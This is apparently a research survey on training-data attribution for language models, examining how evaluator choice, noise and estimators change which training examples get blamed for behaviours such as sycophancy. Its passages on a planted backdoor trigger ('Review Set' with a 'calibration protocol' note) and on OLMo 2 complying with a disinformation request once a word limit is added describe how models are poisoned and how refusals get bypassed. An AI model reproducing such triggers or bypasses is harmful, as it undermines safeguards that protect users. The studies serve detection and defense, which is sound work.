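The two judges' accuracy lists correlate at 0.30. This meets the first criterion because it is well above zero, and the second because lists that share neither behavior nor judge have correlations of 0. The third criterion fails because each judge's accuracy and politeness lists correlate more strongly, at 0.50. The fourth requires at least three behaviors, since two behaviors have only one relation between them and so form no pattern.

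To turn the correlations into shares of variance, write the standardized attribution score of example $z$ for behavior $j$ under judge $k$ as

$$A_{jk}(z) = \sqrt{\tau}\; t_j(z) + \sqrt{\mu}\; m_k(z) + \sqrt{\upsilon}\; u_{jk}(z)$$

Here $t_j$ is the example's effect on the behavior, whichever judge measures it. The term $m_k$ is its effect on anything, such as length, that judge $k$ rewards under every set of criteria, and $u_{jk}$ is everything specific to one list, including noise. The components are uncorrelated and each has variance one. The shares $\tau$, $\mu$ and $\upsilon$ add to one.

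Two lists for the same behavior from different judges have only $t_j$ in common, so their correlation is $\tau$, which is 0.30. Two lists for different behaviors from the same judge have only $m_k$ in common, so their correlation is $\mu$, which is 0.50. About 30% of the variance in the attribution scores therefore comes from the trait and 50% from the evaluator. The remaining 20% is unique to each list. Because the reliability is 0.90, half of this (10% of the total) is noise, and the other half is repeatable but specific to one judge grading one behavior, as when a judge counts citations as accuracy.

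A list with a trait share of 30% correlates with the true effects at $\sqrt{0.30}$, or 0.55. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, only about 35 of the 100 dialogues that Judge 1 ranks highest for accuracy are among the 100 that improve accuracy most. Judge 1's top 100 for accuracy would share about 32 dialogues with its top 100 for politeness, but only about 22 with Judge 2's top 100 for accuracy. A developer who used only Judge 1 might see the 32 shared dialogues and conclude that the same data teach accuracy and politeness.

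### Holding the estimator and the training run fixed

An attribution score also depends on the estimator, the training run and the responses the model happened to write. If any of these varies along with the evaluator, its effect can be mistaken for an effect of the evaluator.

For instance, a developer might compute Judge 1's lists with influence functions and Judge 2's with TRAK. If the two estimators' lists correlate at only 0.6 for an identical target, the same-trait correlation between judges drops from 0.30 to about 0.18. The correlation within each judge stays at 0.50, because all of a judge's lists come from the same estimator. A developer reading the matrix would then attribute the drop to the judges, although the estimators caused it.

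Using one estimator throughout can have the opposite effect and inflate the correlations. In Nautiyal's experiment, gradient size inflated some examples' scores for every target. If such an artifact accounts for 20% of the variance in each list and the other components shrink in proportion, the correlations in the worked example become 0.44 for lists that share a behavior, 0.60 for lists that share a judge and 0.20 for lists that share neither. The last correlation would be zero without the artifact, and subtracting it from the other two leaves 0.24 and 0.40, so the ratio of trait to evaluator is still 3 to 5.

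The training run can also raise the correlations. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) points out that some of the variation in a retrained model's output does not come from the data, and that fixing the initialization and the data order removes it. A matrix from one fixed run is free of that noise, but it describes only that run. A dialogue that happened to come up at a sensitive moment in training may have a large effect on every behavior, which raises all the correlations.

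Alternatively, the developer could treat the estimator and the training seed as further dimensions of the design, which measurement theorists call facets. It would compute every list with two estimators and several seeds, then correlate lists that differ in seed or estimator as well as in judge. A trait share that remains when judge, estimator and seed all differ is much better evidence than one from a single run.

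The choice of sampled responses can also distort the matrix. Campbell and Fiske noted that errors tend to be correlated within a method and independent between methods, which makes the method look more influential than it is. This would happen if Judge 1 graded one batch of responses for both behaviors and Judge 2 graded another batch. Using a fresh batch for every list avoids this problem but adds noise.

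### What noise does to the matrix

Noise lowers every correlation in the matrix. If two lists would correlate at $r$ without noise and have reliabilities $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\mathrm{obs}} = r\,\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

If the developer in the example had sampled far fewer responses, so that the reliability of every list was 0.45 instead of 0.90, the correlations would halve, to 0.15 for the same behavior and 0.25 for the same judge. The trait and the evaluator would still contribute in the ratio 3 to 5, but noise would account for more of the variance. The lower correlations would therefore not mean that the judges agree less about accuracy than before.

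Unequal noise is more misleading. If only Judge 2's lists become noisy, with a reliability of 0.40, the two judges' accuracy lists correlate at 0.20, while Judge 1's own two lists still correlate at 0.50. Judge 1 now appears to have a stronger method effect, though its scores have not changed. Campbell and Fiske warned of this problem. It can be corrected by dividing each correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$, where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two lists, estimated by repeating the procedure that produced them.

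How much noise to expect depends on the task. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured it for the linear datamodeling score by comparing the variance due to training randomness with the variance due to the choice of training subset. Writing $\lambda$ for the ratio of the two and $R$ for the number of retrainings averaged per subset, the noise multiplies the correlation by

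$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

For a small image classifier, the typical $\lambda$ was 3.43, so retraining once per subset preserves 48% of the correlation and retraining five times preserves 77%. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, $\lambda$ was 0.39, and retraining once preserves 85%. Vary and colleagues also showed that two retrainings per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it fairly accurately. Exact leave-one-out lists would be noisier than these figures suggest, because removing one training example changes the data much less than drawing a different subset does.

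A narrow range of training examples also weakens correlations. Campbell and Fiske warned that this happens when the people in a sample hardly differ in the trait. If a developer has already filtered the dialogues for accuracy, the rest may differ little in their effect on accuracy but a lot in their effect on tone. The accuracy lists will then correlate weakly across judges, though the same judges might agree well about an unfiltered dataset.

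### Evaluators that are not separate methods

The design assumes that the methods are distinct, but two judges built on the same base model hardly are. Campbell and Fiske regarded independence as a matter of degree, with agreement between two nearly identical measurements showing reliability and agreement between two entirely different procedures showing validity. Two prompts for the same judge are close to identical measurements, so their agreement mostly shows reliability.

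One of Campbell and Fiske's examples shows how dependence between methods can inflate agreement. Assessment staff and teammates rated clinical psychology students, who also rated themselves. For assertiveness, staff and teammate ratings correlated at 0.71, while teammate and self-ratings correlated at 0.46. The staff had seen the teammates' ratings before giving their own, which may have raised the first correlation. Campbell and Fiske named other possible reasons for the higher figure, such as the outside viewpoint that staff and teammates shared, but they gave most weight to the comparison between teammate and self-ratings because those two methods were clearly separate.

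*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, once differences in how they used the scale were removed. Judges from different families are therefore better candidates for separate methods, though Kohli found that their errors can still be strongly correlated.

A bias that both judges share can affect the matrix in two ways. If both judges reward length whatever they are grading, training examples that lengthen replies rank high on all four lists. This raises the correlation between lists that share neither behavior nor judge above zero, which is a visible warning. If both judges instead mistake a confident tone for accuracy but ignore it when they grade politeness, examples that make the model sound confident will rank high on both accuracy lists and on neither politeness list. In the matrix, this shared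 error is indistinguishable from a trait effect. If confidence supplied 0.10 of the 0.30 in the worked example, the true trait share would be 20%, but the matrix entries would be the same.

Judges share some faults that are specific to one trait. All seven of Chen and colleagues' judges detected a larger share of the edits that widened a claim (38.3% on average) than of those that made it more confident (26.2%). Two of these judges could therefore agree about which training examples make a model overclaim while both responding mainly to scope.

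Models' self-reports and LLM judges' ratings may also share something that people's ratings lack. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 25 language models fill in questionnaires about their own habits, while people and LLM judges rated their responses. For responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the self-reports correlated with the LLM judges' ratings at 0.53 but with people's ratings at only 0.18. People's and LLM judges' ratings correlated at 0.59. With only 25 models, this pattern could still be chance variation around a single common factor, and Contreras calls the evidence suggestive.

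The best reply to this objection is to include a method that is not a language model. People can supply the scores that the policy gradient needs. To score accuracy, they could check each factual statement, which is slow but much less susceptible to tone. Quick preference votes are a weaker choice. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor that saw only surface features such as length and punctuation reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. A judge can therefore agree with such votes because it favors the same formatting.

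### Correlated traits and unstable factor models

The worked example also assumed that accuracy and politeness are unrelated, but many behaviors are related. Dialogues that teach a model to check its work, for example, may make it both more accurate and more helpful, in which case the scores for those two behaviors should be correlated under any evaluator.

Suppose the correlations had been 0.40 for the same behavior, 0.60 for the same judge and 0.10 for lists that share neither. Let the true effects on the two behaviors correlate at $\varphi_t$ and the two judges' habits at $\varphi_m$. The three correlations are then

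$$\tau + \mu\varphi_m = 0.40, \qquad \mu + \tau\varphi_t = 0.60, \qquad \tau\varphi_t + \mu\varphi_m = 0.10$$

These are three equations with four unknowns. If only the behaviors are correlated, the trait share is 40% and the evaluator share is 50%. If only the judges' habits are correlated, the trait share is 30% and the evaluator share is 60%. Both solutions satisfy the equations exactly, as do intermediate ones.

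Campbell and Fiske described the same ambiguity in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used verbal and pictorial questions. One analysis assigned 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor, 21.5% to the form of the question and 11.5% to the subject. The general factor could have been workshop experience, which helps with both subjects, or skill at taking multiple-choice tests. They concluded that interpreting this factor would require more distinct traits and methods.

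Researchers often analyze such matrices with factor models that estimate all the trait and method components at once. These models are often unstable. A larger matrix provides more equations, but they add little information when the measures all depend on their trait and method to a similar degree. The fitting program may then fail to converge, or it may return impossible results such as a negative variance. Small changes in the model's assumptions can also move variance from traits to methods.

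A developer can avoid most of this trouble by subtracting the correlation for lists that share neither behavior nor judge from the correlations for lists that share just one of them. The difference is 0.30 for a shared behavior and 0.50 for a shared judge, whichever solution is right. The 0.30 includes only the trait variance specific to one behavior, so it understates the full trait share if the behaviors are related. To narrow that gap, Campbell and Fiske recommended including at least two traits that theory predicts to be independent. They also preferred reading the whole matrix carefully to relying on any summary statistic. A developer can estimate margins of error for the differences by resampling the training examples, keeping near-copies together so that they do not count as independent evidence.

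Someone also has to decide what counts as the trait. Campbell and Fiske observed that one researcher's unwanted response habit may be what another wants to measure. If users want warm replies, a judge's preference for warmth is part of helpfulness, but it will wrongly appear in the matrix as evaluator variance if only one judge has it.

### An empty matrix

A limited search of arXiv found no study that fills in this matrix with attribution scores. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod scheme for evaluating language models, but its methods are prompt changes, such as paraphrase and translation, and it does not apply the scheme to training data. Desai and colleagues use whole models as their units of analysis. Li and colleagues cover several behaviors, but their analysis of PPO uses only one reward model.

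The shares of 30% and 50% in the worked example are therefore only illustrative, and the real figures may be better or worse. Measuring them would take relatively little work with a gradient-based estimator, because the gradients of the training examples are the same for every list. Each further combination of behavior and judge requires only another round of grading and one more target gradient.

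## How data rankings change when the evaluator changes

To measure directly how much an evaluator matters, one would compute attribution scores twice for the same model and training data, using a different reward model each time. Existing studies each do only part of this. Some score individual training examples but change only a simple measure of behavior, such as which words of an answer are counted. Others compare learned evaluators, but on whole datasets or training stages.

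### Three choices behind an influence score

Li and colleagues argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an example's influence has no definite value without three choices: the behavior $B$ to measure, the intervention on the example (such as removing it or giving it more weight), and the training process that turns the intervention into a new model. Influence is the average change in $B$ from the original model to the new one. Leave-one-out, influence functions and TracIn differ in the intervention or the training process, so two of them can rank the same data differently without either being wrong. Changing the evaluator can also change the ranking, because it changes $B$.

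In their exact calculations with the clothing-image classifier, the researchers took one gradient step on each of 1,000 training images and recorded how it changed four measures on each test image: loss, logit, hard margin and soft margin. The loss depends on the classifier's outputs for all the classes, while the logit is the raw output for the correct class alone. The hard margin is the correct class's raw output minus the highest raw output among the other classes, and the soft margin is a smoothed version that takes all the other classes into account.

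Kendall's tau was 0.75 between the loss ranking and the hard-margin ranking. It was 0.41 between the loss and the logit, so they ordered about 70% of pairs the same way. Some disagreement is expected, because a training step that only lowers the outputs for other classes improves the loss but leaves the logit unchanged. The top of the list was more stable, with 79% of the highest-ranked 5% in common. But the loss and the logit agreed on whether an image helped or harmed in only 57% of cases. In the other 43%, whether a filter that drops every harmful example kept the image would depend on which of the two it used.

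The training process mattered even more here. Exact rankings after a single gradient step were almost unrelated to those from re-optimizing the classifier (tau = 0.04). This is another reason to keep the estimator fixed when comparing evaluators.

The soft margin gave the same ranking as the loss, because one always rises when the other falls. But when the target is an average score, two reward models can put all responses in the same order and still rank the training data differently. Suppose a model can give a poor, a fair or a good reply to a prompt. One reward model scores these replies 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 1, 2 and 10. Training on example X moves 0.02 of the probability from the poor reply to the fair one, and training on example Y moves 0.015 from the fair reply to the good one. Under the first reward model, X scores 0.02 and Y scores 0.015, so X ranks higher. Under the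 second, X still scores 0.02 but Y scores 0.12, so Y ranks higher.

### Corrupted answers and corrupted explanations

Li and colleagues then moved to a language model, Qwen3-8B, where exact computation is infeasible. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions with written explanations. In 500 of the examples, they replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. One example explains that a car key is about 2 inches long and then selects "2 feet". In another 500, they kept the correct answer but replaced the explanation with one from a different question.

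Four estimators ranked the training examples using four measures of behavior: the loss over the whole response, the loss over the explanation only, the logit of the answer letter, and that letter's margin over the highest-scoring alternative. The researchers graded each ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if all the corrupted examples of the relevant kind come first and about 0.10 if the order is random.

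When the evaluator was the answer logit or the answer margin, the AUPRC for finding corrupted answers was between 0.64 and 0.94. With the explanation loss, it was between 0.11 and 0.13, hardly better than chance. The explanation loss was better at finding corrupted explanations. GradSim, which compares gradients at the final model only, reached 0.596 on that task with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. The loss over the whole response, a common default, was poor at finding wrong answers, probably because averaging over a long explanation dilutes the effect of the one token that gives the answer.

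A second experiment planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears. In 500 examples, the prompt had the heading "Review Set" and a note saying that a "calibration protocol" was active, and the answer was wrong. Another 500 examples had the same kind of note under the heading "Practice Set", with correct answers. After training, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 81% of new prompts with the full trigger.

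With TracIn, changing the measure from the response loss to the answer logit raised the AUPRC for finding the poisoned examples from 0.481 to 0.872 and reduced its standard deviation across three training runs from 0.22 to 0.03. The other three estimators improved only from about 0.09 to about 0.2, so how much the better measure helped depended on the estimator.

Retraining confirmed the difference. When the researchers removed the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest by the answer logit, the backdoor worked on 5.3% of triggered prompts, compared with 5.0% after removing exactly the poisoned examples. When they removed the top 500 by response loss, it still worked on 56% on average, with large differences between runs. The pattern held for two other models, though less strongly for Llama 3.1 8B, where the AUPRC rose from 0.115 to 0.464. On that model, a simple comparison of internal representations,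 which uses no behavior measure, had an average AUPRC of 0.626.

The prompts and the target answer mattered as much as the measure. TracIn with the answer logit fell from 0.872 to 0.308 when the prompts lacked the trigger, and to 0.061 when the prompts had the trigger but the target was the correct answer, which the poisoned examples make less likely. In reinforcement learning, Nautiyal similarly found that the only signal that held up in all three training runs needed a target built from places where the behavior occurs. A developer who averages a reward model's scores over prompts that never elicit sycophancy is unlikely to find the data that caused it, however good the reward model is.

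The best measure also depends on the estimator. In an image dataset where 20% of the labels were wrong, switching the measure from the loss to the logit raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered an influence-function method's AUPRC from 0.535 to 0.421. A measure that works best with an estimator that needs little compute may therefore not work best with another.

These experiments are the closest evidence available because they measure attribution for individual examples. But they use losses and logits for fixed answers, not the scores of reward models or LLM judges on sampled responses. The explanation loss and the answer logit are also computed from different parts of the text, so they were bound to disagree more than two reward models both meant to score helpfulness. The drop from 0.9 to 0.1 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of swapping reward models. It does show that,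 with the same model, data and estimator, the choice of measure can determine whether attribution finds the responsible examples.

### Two metrics for one classifier

Measures that sound interchangeable can also disagree. Data valuation, a field close to attribution, assigns each training example a share of the credit for a model's performance. A common method, the Shapley value, averages how much performance improves when the example is added to data subsets of every size. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, computed such values for eight public datasets, measuring performance first by accuracy and then by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier flags.

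On a breast cancer dataset, the two rankings of the training examples were nearly identical, with a tau of 0.95. Tau was −0.19 on a dataset about Titanic passengers. On a credit dataset it was −0.47, which means the rankings ordered only about a quarter of pairs the same way. Both metrics are standard for the same task, and few people would expect an example that is valuable under one to be harmful under the other.

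Much of this disagreement came from the valuation method. The Banzhaf value, which gives most weight to subsets about half the size of the full dataset, had a tau of 0.87 on the credit data. On another dataset, however, it was less stable than the Shapley value, with a tau of 0.40 compared with 0.67.

Tamine and colleagues explain the instability with a geometric picture that also fits evaluator bias. Each training example is a point whose coordinates are its values under two basic measures. Any weighted mixture of the two measures is a direction in the plane, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. For a biased evaluator, the coordinates are the example's effect on the trait ($I_T$) and on the irrelevant feature ($I_Q$), and the direction is $(1, b)$. Changing the evaluator rotates this direction, and two examples swap places in the ranking when the direction becomes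 perpendicular to the line between them. In the earlier example with three dialogues, A and B swap when $b$ passes 0.27.

With this picture, a developer can check how stable a ranking is without choosing one evaluator. Once they have both coordinates for every example, they can compute the ranking for any mixture without further training. Tamine and colleagues say this would be useful for balancing helpfulness and harmlessness in language models, but they tested the idea on classifiers.

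Large shifts in rank also don't necessarily change many decisions. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) reports that the median example's rank can move considerably with the choice of performance measure. But for a filter that drops the lowest-ranked 10%, only 2% to 5% of all examples were dropped under some measures and kept under others. At least half of the dropped examples were therefore the same under every measure tested.

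### Reward models that grade the training data

Some studies use learned evaluators to grade the training examples themselves. A grade describes how good an example looks, not what a model learns from it, so grading is not attribution. But researchers can use the grades to compare two evaluators example by example.

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) looked for the most useful pairs in preference datasets. For each pair, they calculated how much higher the preferred response scored than the rejected one under each of two evaluators. One was a public Skywork reward model, and the other was a small language model they had trained with DPO on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset. The small model's implicit reward for a response is how much training raised that response's log-probability.

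The two leads correlated only weakly, and many pairs had a large positive lead under one evaluator but a large negative lead under the other. But two implicit rewards from models of different sizes agreed closely, which fits the general pattern that evaluators with a shared origin have similar preferences.

Deng and colleagues then trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on the 2,000 pairs with the largest leads under each evaluator. The table shows the resulting models' win rates, judged by GPT-4.

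| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Top 2,000 by the Skywork model | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Top 2,000 by the implicit reward | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

The Skywork model's selection was far better for summaries, and the implicit reward's selection was better for dialogues. Each did worse than a random selection on one task. With 400 test prompts per task, sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps of 10 and 35 points. So the choice of evaluator changed which data looked best, and this affected how well the trained model performed, at least as judged by GPT-4. The win rates describe each subset as a whole, so they don't show which pairs helped.

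### Judges that favor their own students

In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues instead varied the evaluator after training. GPT-4o and Gemini each favored the student trained on its own answers. The students shared a base model and the same 30,000 prompts, so comparing two students amounts to comparing their training datasets.

The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking of datasets. The Mistral students had a 23.6% advantage, or leakage, when their own teachers judged them. At that level, ignoring ties, the two judges will disagree about which dataset is better unless one student wins more than about 61% of comparisons on average. For students based on Qwen 2.5 14B, a larger model, leakage was 27.9%, which raises the threshold to about 63%. GPT-4o and Llama had almost no leakage between them, so they would nearly always rank their datasets in the same order.

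Leakage also persisted through a second generation of training data. The researchers had a student model write new answers and trained a fresh model on them. The original teachers still favored models descended from them, with leakage of 19.3% on the old prompts and 22.3% on new ones. A record of which model wrote each training example would not have revealed the connection.

The effect was weaker when the judge was a model related to the teacher. Leakage was 8.9% with closely related models, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student, and 2.8% with older models from the same families.

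When asked directly, the judges did no better than guessing at recognizing their students' writing, although a small classifier trained to do this identified which of three students had written a response 82% of the time. The effect was weakest for questions with definite answers, such as math problems, and stronger for writing and programming. It is therefore most likely to distort rankings for open-ended behavior, which requires an evaluator.

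The experiment gives evidence only about whole datasets, so it doesn't show whether the teacher's style is spread evenly over the 30,000 answers or comes mainly from a few thousand of them. If the style is spread evenly, changing the judge might hardly change a ranking within one teacher's dataset, but it would change a ranking of a mixed dataset.

### The 1,000 longest responses

An older experiment tested response length, a feature that evaluators are known to like. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses in Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 machine-written instructions and responses. They compared this set with the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 had rated highest, and with LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that people had selected or written by hand. With GPT-4 as the judge,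 the Llama 2 7B model trained on the longest responses beat the one trained on LIMA in 46% of cases, lost in 28% and tied in the rest.

The obvious objection is that training on long responses produces long replies, and GPT-4 likes long replies. Zhao and colleagues took this seriously and offered several pieces of evidence against it:

- The LIMA model's replies were about as long and still lost.
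- With Mistral 7B, they used prompts to bring the models' replies to similar lengths, for example 184 tokens against 197 for the model trained on all of Alpaca. GPT-4 and a second judge, PaLM 2, still preferred the model trained on the longest responses.
- People who had instructions to ignore length preferred its replies to those of the full-Alpaca model in 71% of 425 comparisons.
- On benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, which need no judge, it did about as well as the model trained on GPT-3.5's favorites.

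They also forced the competing Llama 2 models to keep writing past where they would have stopped. That is a weaker control, because the added text may be bad.

They call this conclusive evidence that length bias does not explain their results. It makes reply length alone an unlikely explanation for GPT-4's preference, but other habits that long examples teach and judges favor could still explain it, such as the more engaging tone the researchers noticed. PaLM 2 could share GPT-4's preference for those habits, just as Hu and colleagues' second toxicity detector could have shared an error with the first. The human comparison is better evidence, but it did not include LIMA or GPT-3.5's favorites. On the knowledge benchmarks, LIMA was clearly ahead of the longest responses.

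The ranking of the datasets also changed with the test. For Mistral 7B, the results on two standard benchmarks were as follows.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate) | MT-Bench (grade out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 1,000 | 7.13% | 5.80 |
| LIMA | 6.76% | 6.18 |
| GPT-3.5's top 1,000 | 4.91% | 6.06 |
| All of Alpaca | 3.42% | 5.35 |

The longest responses ranked first on AlpacaEval and third on MT-Bench. AlpacaEval compares each reply with a reference reply, while MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade replies on a scale. The questions differ too, so the judging format may not explain the change in rank. The base models are now obsolete, and the gaps on MT-Bench are small.

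GPT-3.5 had given most of the longest examples a rating of only 3.5 out of 5, below the 4.5 needed to enter the original set of favorites. GPT-3.5 graded the training examples, while GPT-4 graded what models wrote after training on them, so their ratings don't necessarily conflict. A rambling answer can be mediocre and still teach a model to explain itself. Attribution aims to measure how examples affect the trained model, though here too the researchers measured this only for sets of 1,000.

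### When agreement is sycophancy

Researchers have also tried to attribute sycophancy to a stage of training, and the answer depends on how they measure it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on successive checkpoints of three open models. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. A benchmark by Perez and colleagues measures agreement with the user's opinions, and ELEPHANT measures how much a model protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

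Supervised fine-tuning of the model Tülu 3 lowered its SycEval score from 59.0% to 50.9%, but raised its opinion agreement from 72.1% to 84.8% and its ELEPHANT score from 47.5% to 74.5%. The later stages, which include training on preferences, lowered the SycEval score by another 5.2 points, raised opinion agreement by 8.7 points and hardly changed the ELEPHANT score. Preference data would therefore appear to have made Tülu 3 less sycophantic if measured only by SycEval, but more sycophantic if measured only by the opinion questions.

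Across all three models, the stages after supervised fine-tuning raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. But their benchmarks differ in both the behavior they test and the LLM judge that grades it, and either difference could explain why the results disagree.

They also ranked individual datasets by how strongly the text activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers describe this result as suggestive, not causal. They built the direction from the opinion questions, so it is another evaluator, and a direction built from cases of pushback might rank the datasets differently.

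All three benchmarks try to define when agreement is a fault, but many claims about preference data are based only on agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built a grader that distinguishes agreement from sycophancy. An LLM judge first classifies the user's claim, using categories such as valid, contested, unsupported and plainly wrong. It then rates how far the response endorses the claim, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. Agreeing that the Earth orbits the Sun counts as endorsement but not as sycophancy. The grader matched the researchers' own majority label on 92% of 299 examples and did about as well on 99 held-out ones.

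They applied it to three collections of human preferences: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
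|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In the top row, people favor agreement in all three datasets, though only slightly in the last. The other rows show that part of this preference comes from cases where the user was right, and that people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable response to invalid moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, however, the preference for agreement was strongest when users made invalid moral claims. Training on preference data can therefore still make a model sycophantic, but how much depends on who gave the preferences and what the users were claiming.

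Attribution would rank different examples highly under the two definitions. Suppose an annotator preferred an answer that confirmed a user's correct understanding of a medicine's side effects. If the evaluator measures agreement, this comparison could rank high as a cause of sycophancy, and a developer who removed it would be removing good data. If the evaluator checks whether the agreement was warranted, the comparison should rank lower. Its score might still be above zero because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a model trained on many justified agreements could learn to agree in general. Their audit doesn't test this, since it describes the labels of whole datasets and trains no model on them.

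In a separate experiment, the researchers did train models, and they varied the evaluator used in training. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one set of grading criteria that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. The researchers then trained a small Llama model with GRPO on the same prompts under each set, using an LLM judge to score responses against the criteria. The criteria for supportiveness, for example, rewarded responses that "validate their views".

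After 1,000 steps, models trained with the emphasized values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for models trained with the opposite values. The gap was positive for all 20 values, while for 20 values picked at random it was positive for some and negative for others. Three points is a modest gap, given that the values were chosen to produce an effect. But when a judge supplies the reward, a model can learn different things from the same prompt under different criteria, so part of an example's actual influence in reinforcement learning comes from the evaluator that graded it.

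## Whether acting on the ranked data changes behavior

In the retraining test, a developer changes the training examples that attribution ranked highest, retrains the model, and checks whether its behavior changes. Measuring open-ended behavior after retraining usually means using an evaluator again.

### What the test compares

In the simplest test, the developer removes the highest-ranked examples, retrains from the same starting model with the same settings, and measures the behavior. The original model is a poor baseline because retraining changes behavior even on the same data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that a model retrained on all the data with a new random seed got only about 86% of the facts that the original model had answered correctly. Comparing against the original model would wrongly attribute that drop of about 14% to the removal.

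Removing data also shortens training, which can weaken a behavior no matter which examples go. The developer therefore needs a control model, retrained after removing the same number of random examples. If $M$ is the measured amount of the behavior, the effect of the ranking is

$$\Delta_M = M(\theta_{\text{random}}) - M(\theta_{\text{top}})$$

where $\theta_{\text{top}}$ is the model retrained without the highest-ranked examples and $\theta_{\text{random}}$ is the control. A positive value means that the ranking found examples that contribute more than average.

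Acting on attribution rankings can change a model's behavior as expected when the measurement is simple. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studied how language models learn grammatical constructions from sentences that do not contain them. For 15 grammatical phenomena and five models, the researchers removed the most influential of these sentences and compared the result with that of removing a matched random group. Accuracy fell further after the targeted removal in all 75 comparisons.

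### When one evaluator does everything

The test is circular when the same evaluator supplies the training reward, the attribution target and the final measurement. Suppose a reward model that favors length fills all three roles. Removing the examples that lengthened the trained model's answers will then lower the average reward, as attribution predicted, and the developer will conclude that these examples had made the model helpful.

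The earlier error model shows how misleading this can be. With a length bias of $b = 0.5$ and dialogues that differ mostly in their effect on length, only 39% of the variance in the attribution scores came from the trait. If the dialogues' effects are additive, roughly the same share applies to the retraining test. For each point that targeted removal lowers the reward beyond random removal, 0.39 points come from lower helpfulness and 0.61 from shorter answers. A second evaluator with half the length bias would record a drop of 0.70 points, and an unbiased one 0.39.

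A circular test is evidence that the estimator correctly predicted how the score would respond, but not that the score measures the trait. Evidence for that requires a final measurement with an instrument that does not share the first one's bias, which is why Hu and colleagues used a second toxicity detector.

### Filtering out a harmful behavior

Filtering training data has worked against a harmful behavior that nobody had planted. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public training data and intermediate checkpoints. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the user added "(no more than 50 words)".

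The researchers collected 150 harmful requests that showed this change. For each, they took the model's internal activations on the new, compliant response and subtracted those on the old refusal. They averaged these differences to get a direction in the model's activation space, called a probe. They then computed the same kind of difference between the accepted and rejected responses in each of the 378,000 DPO training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences aligned with the probe. Because this ranking measures similarity and doesn't estimate the effect of removing pairs, the retraining test was essential.

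| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected labels of those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs that involve any of four source models | 84% |

The first two changes affect only 8% of the data. The third is much less selective, removing every pair that involves one of four language models. Twenty models wrote the responses, so if all were equally common, this would discard about 37% of the data.

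When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, ranking by the probe reduced the behavior more than ranking by an adaptation of the gradient method LESS or by how much more toxic an LLM judge found the accepted response than the rejected one. Both alternatives reduced it more than the probe did when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs.

The study is partly circular because it used GPT-5-mini at nearly every stage. GPT-5-mini's scores of responses determined which 150 requests went into the probe. The model also classified test requests as harmful or not, produced the rival judge's ranking, and graded the retrained models. The training labels came from a different model, GPT-4o.

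This overlap probably matters little for the main finding. Refusal and compliance are easy to tell apart, and the highest-ranked pairs visibly reward compliance with explicit or demeaning requests. Using GPT-5-mini for the final grades should also have favored GPT-5-mini's own ranking, yet the probe did better at the largest size. The shared evaluator is a greater concern for borderline requests. One pair at the opposite end of the ranking rewards a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. If GPT-5-mini classifies mild mockery as harmful, teaching the model to refuse such requests would count as an improvement. Goodfire did find slightly more refusals of harmless requests after filtering and swapping.

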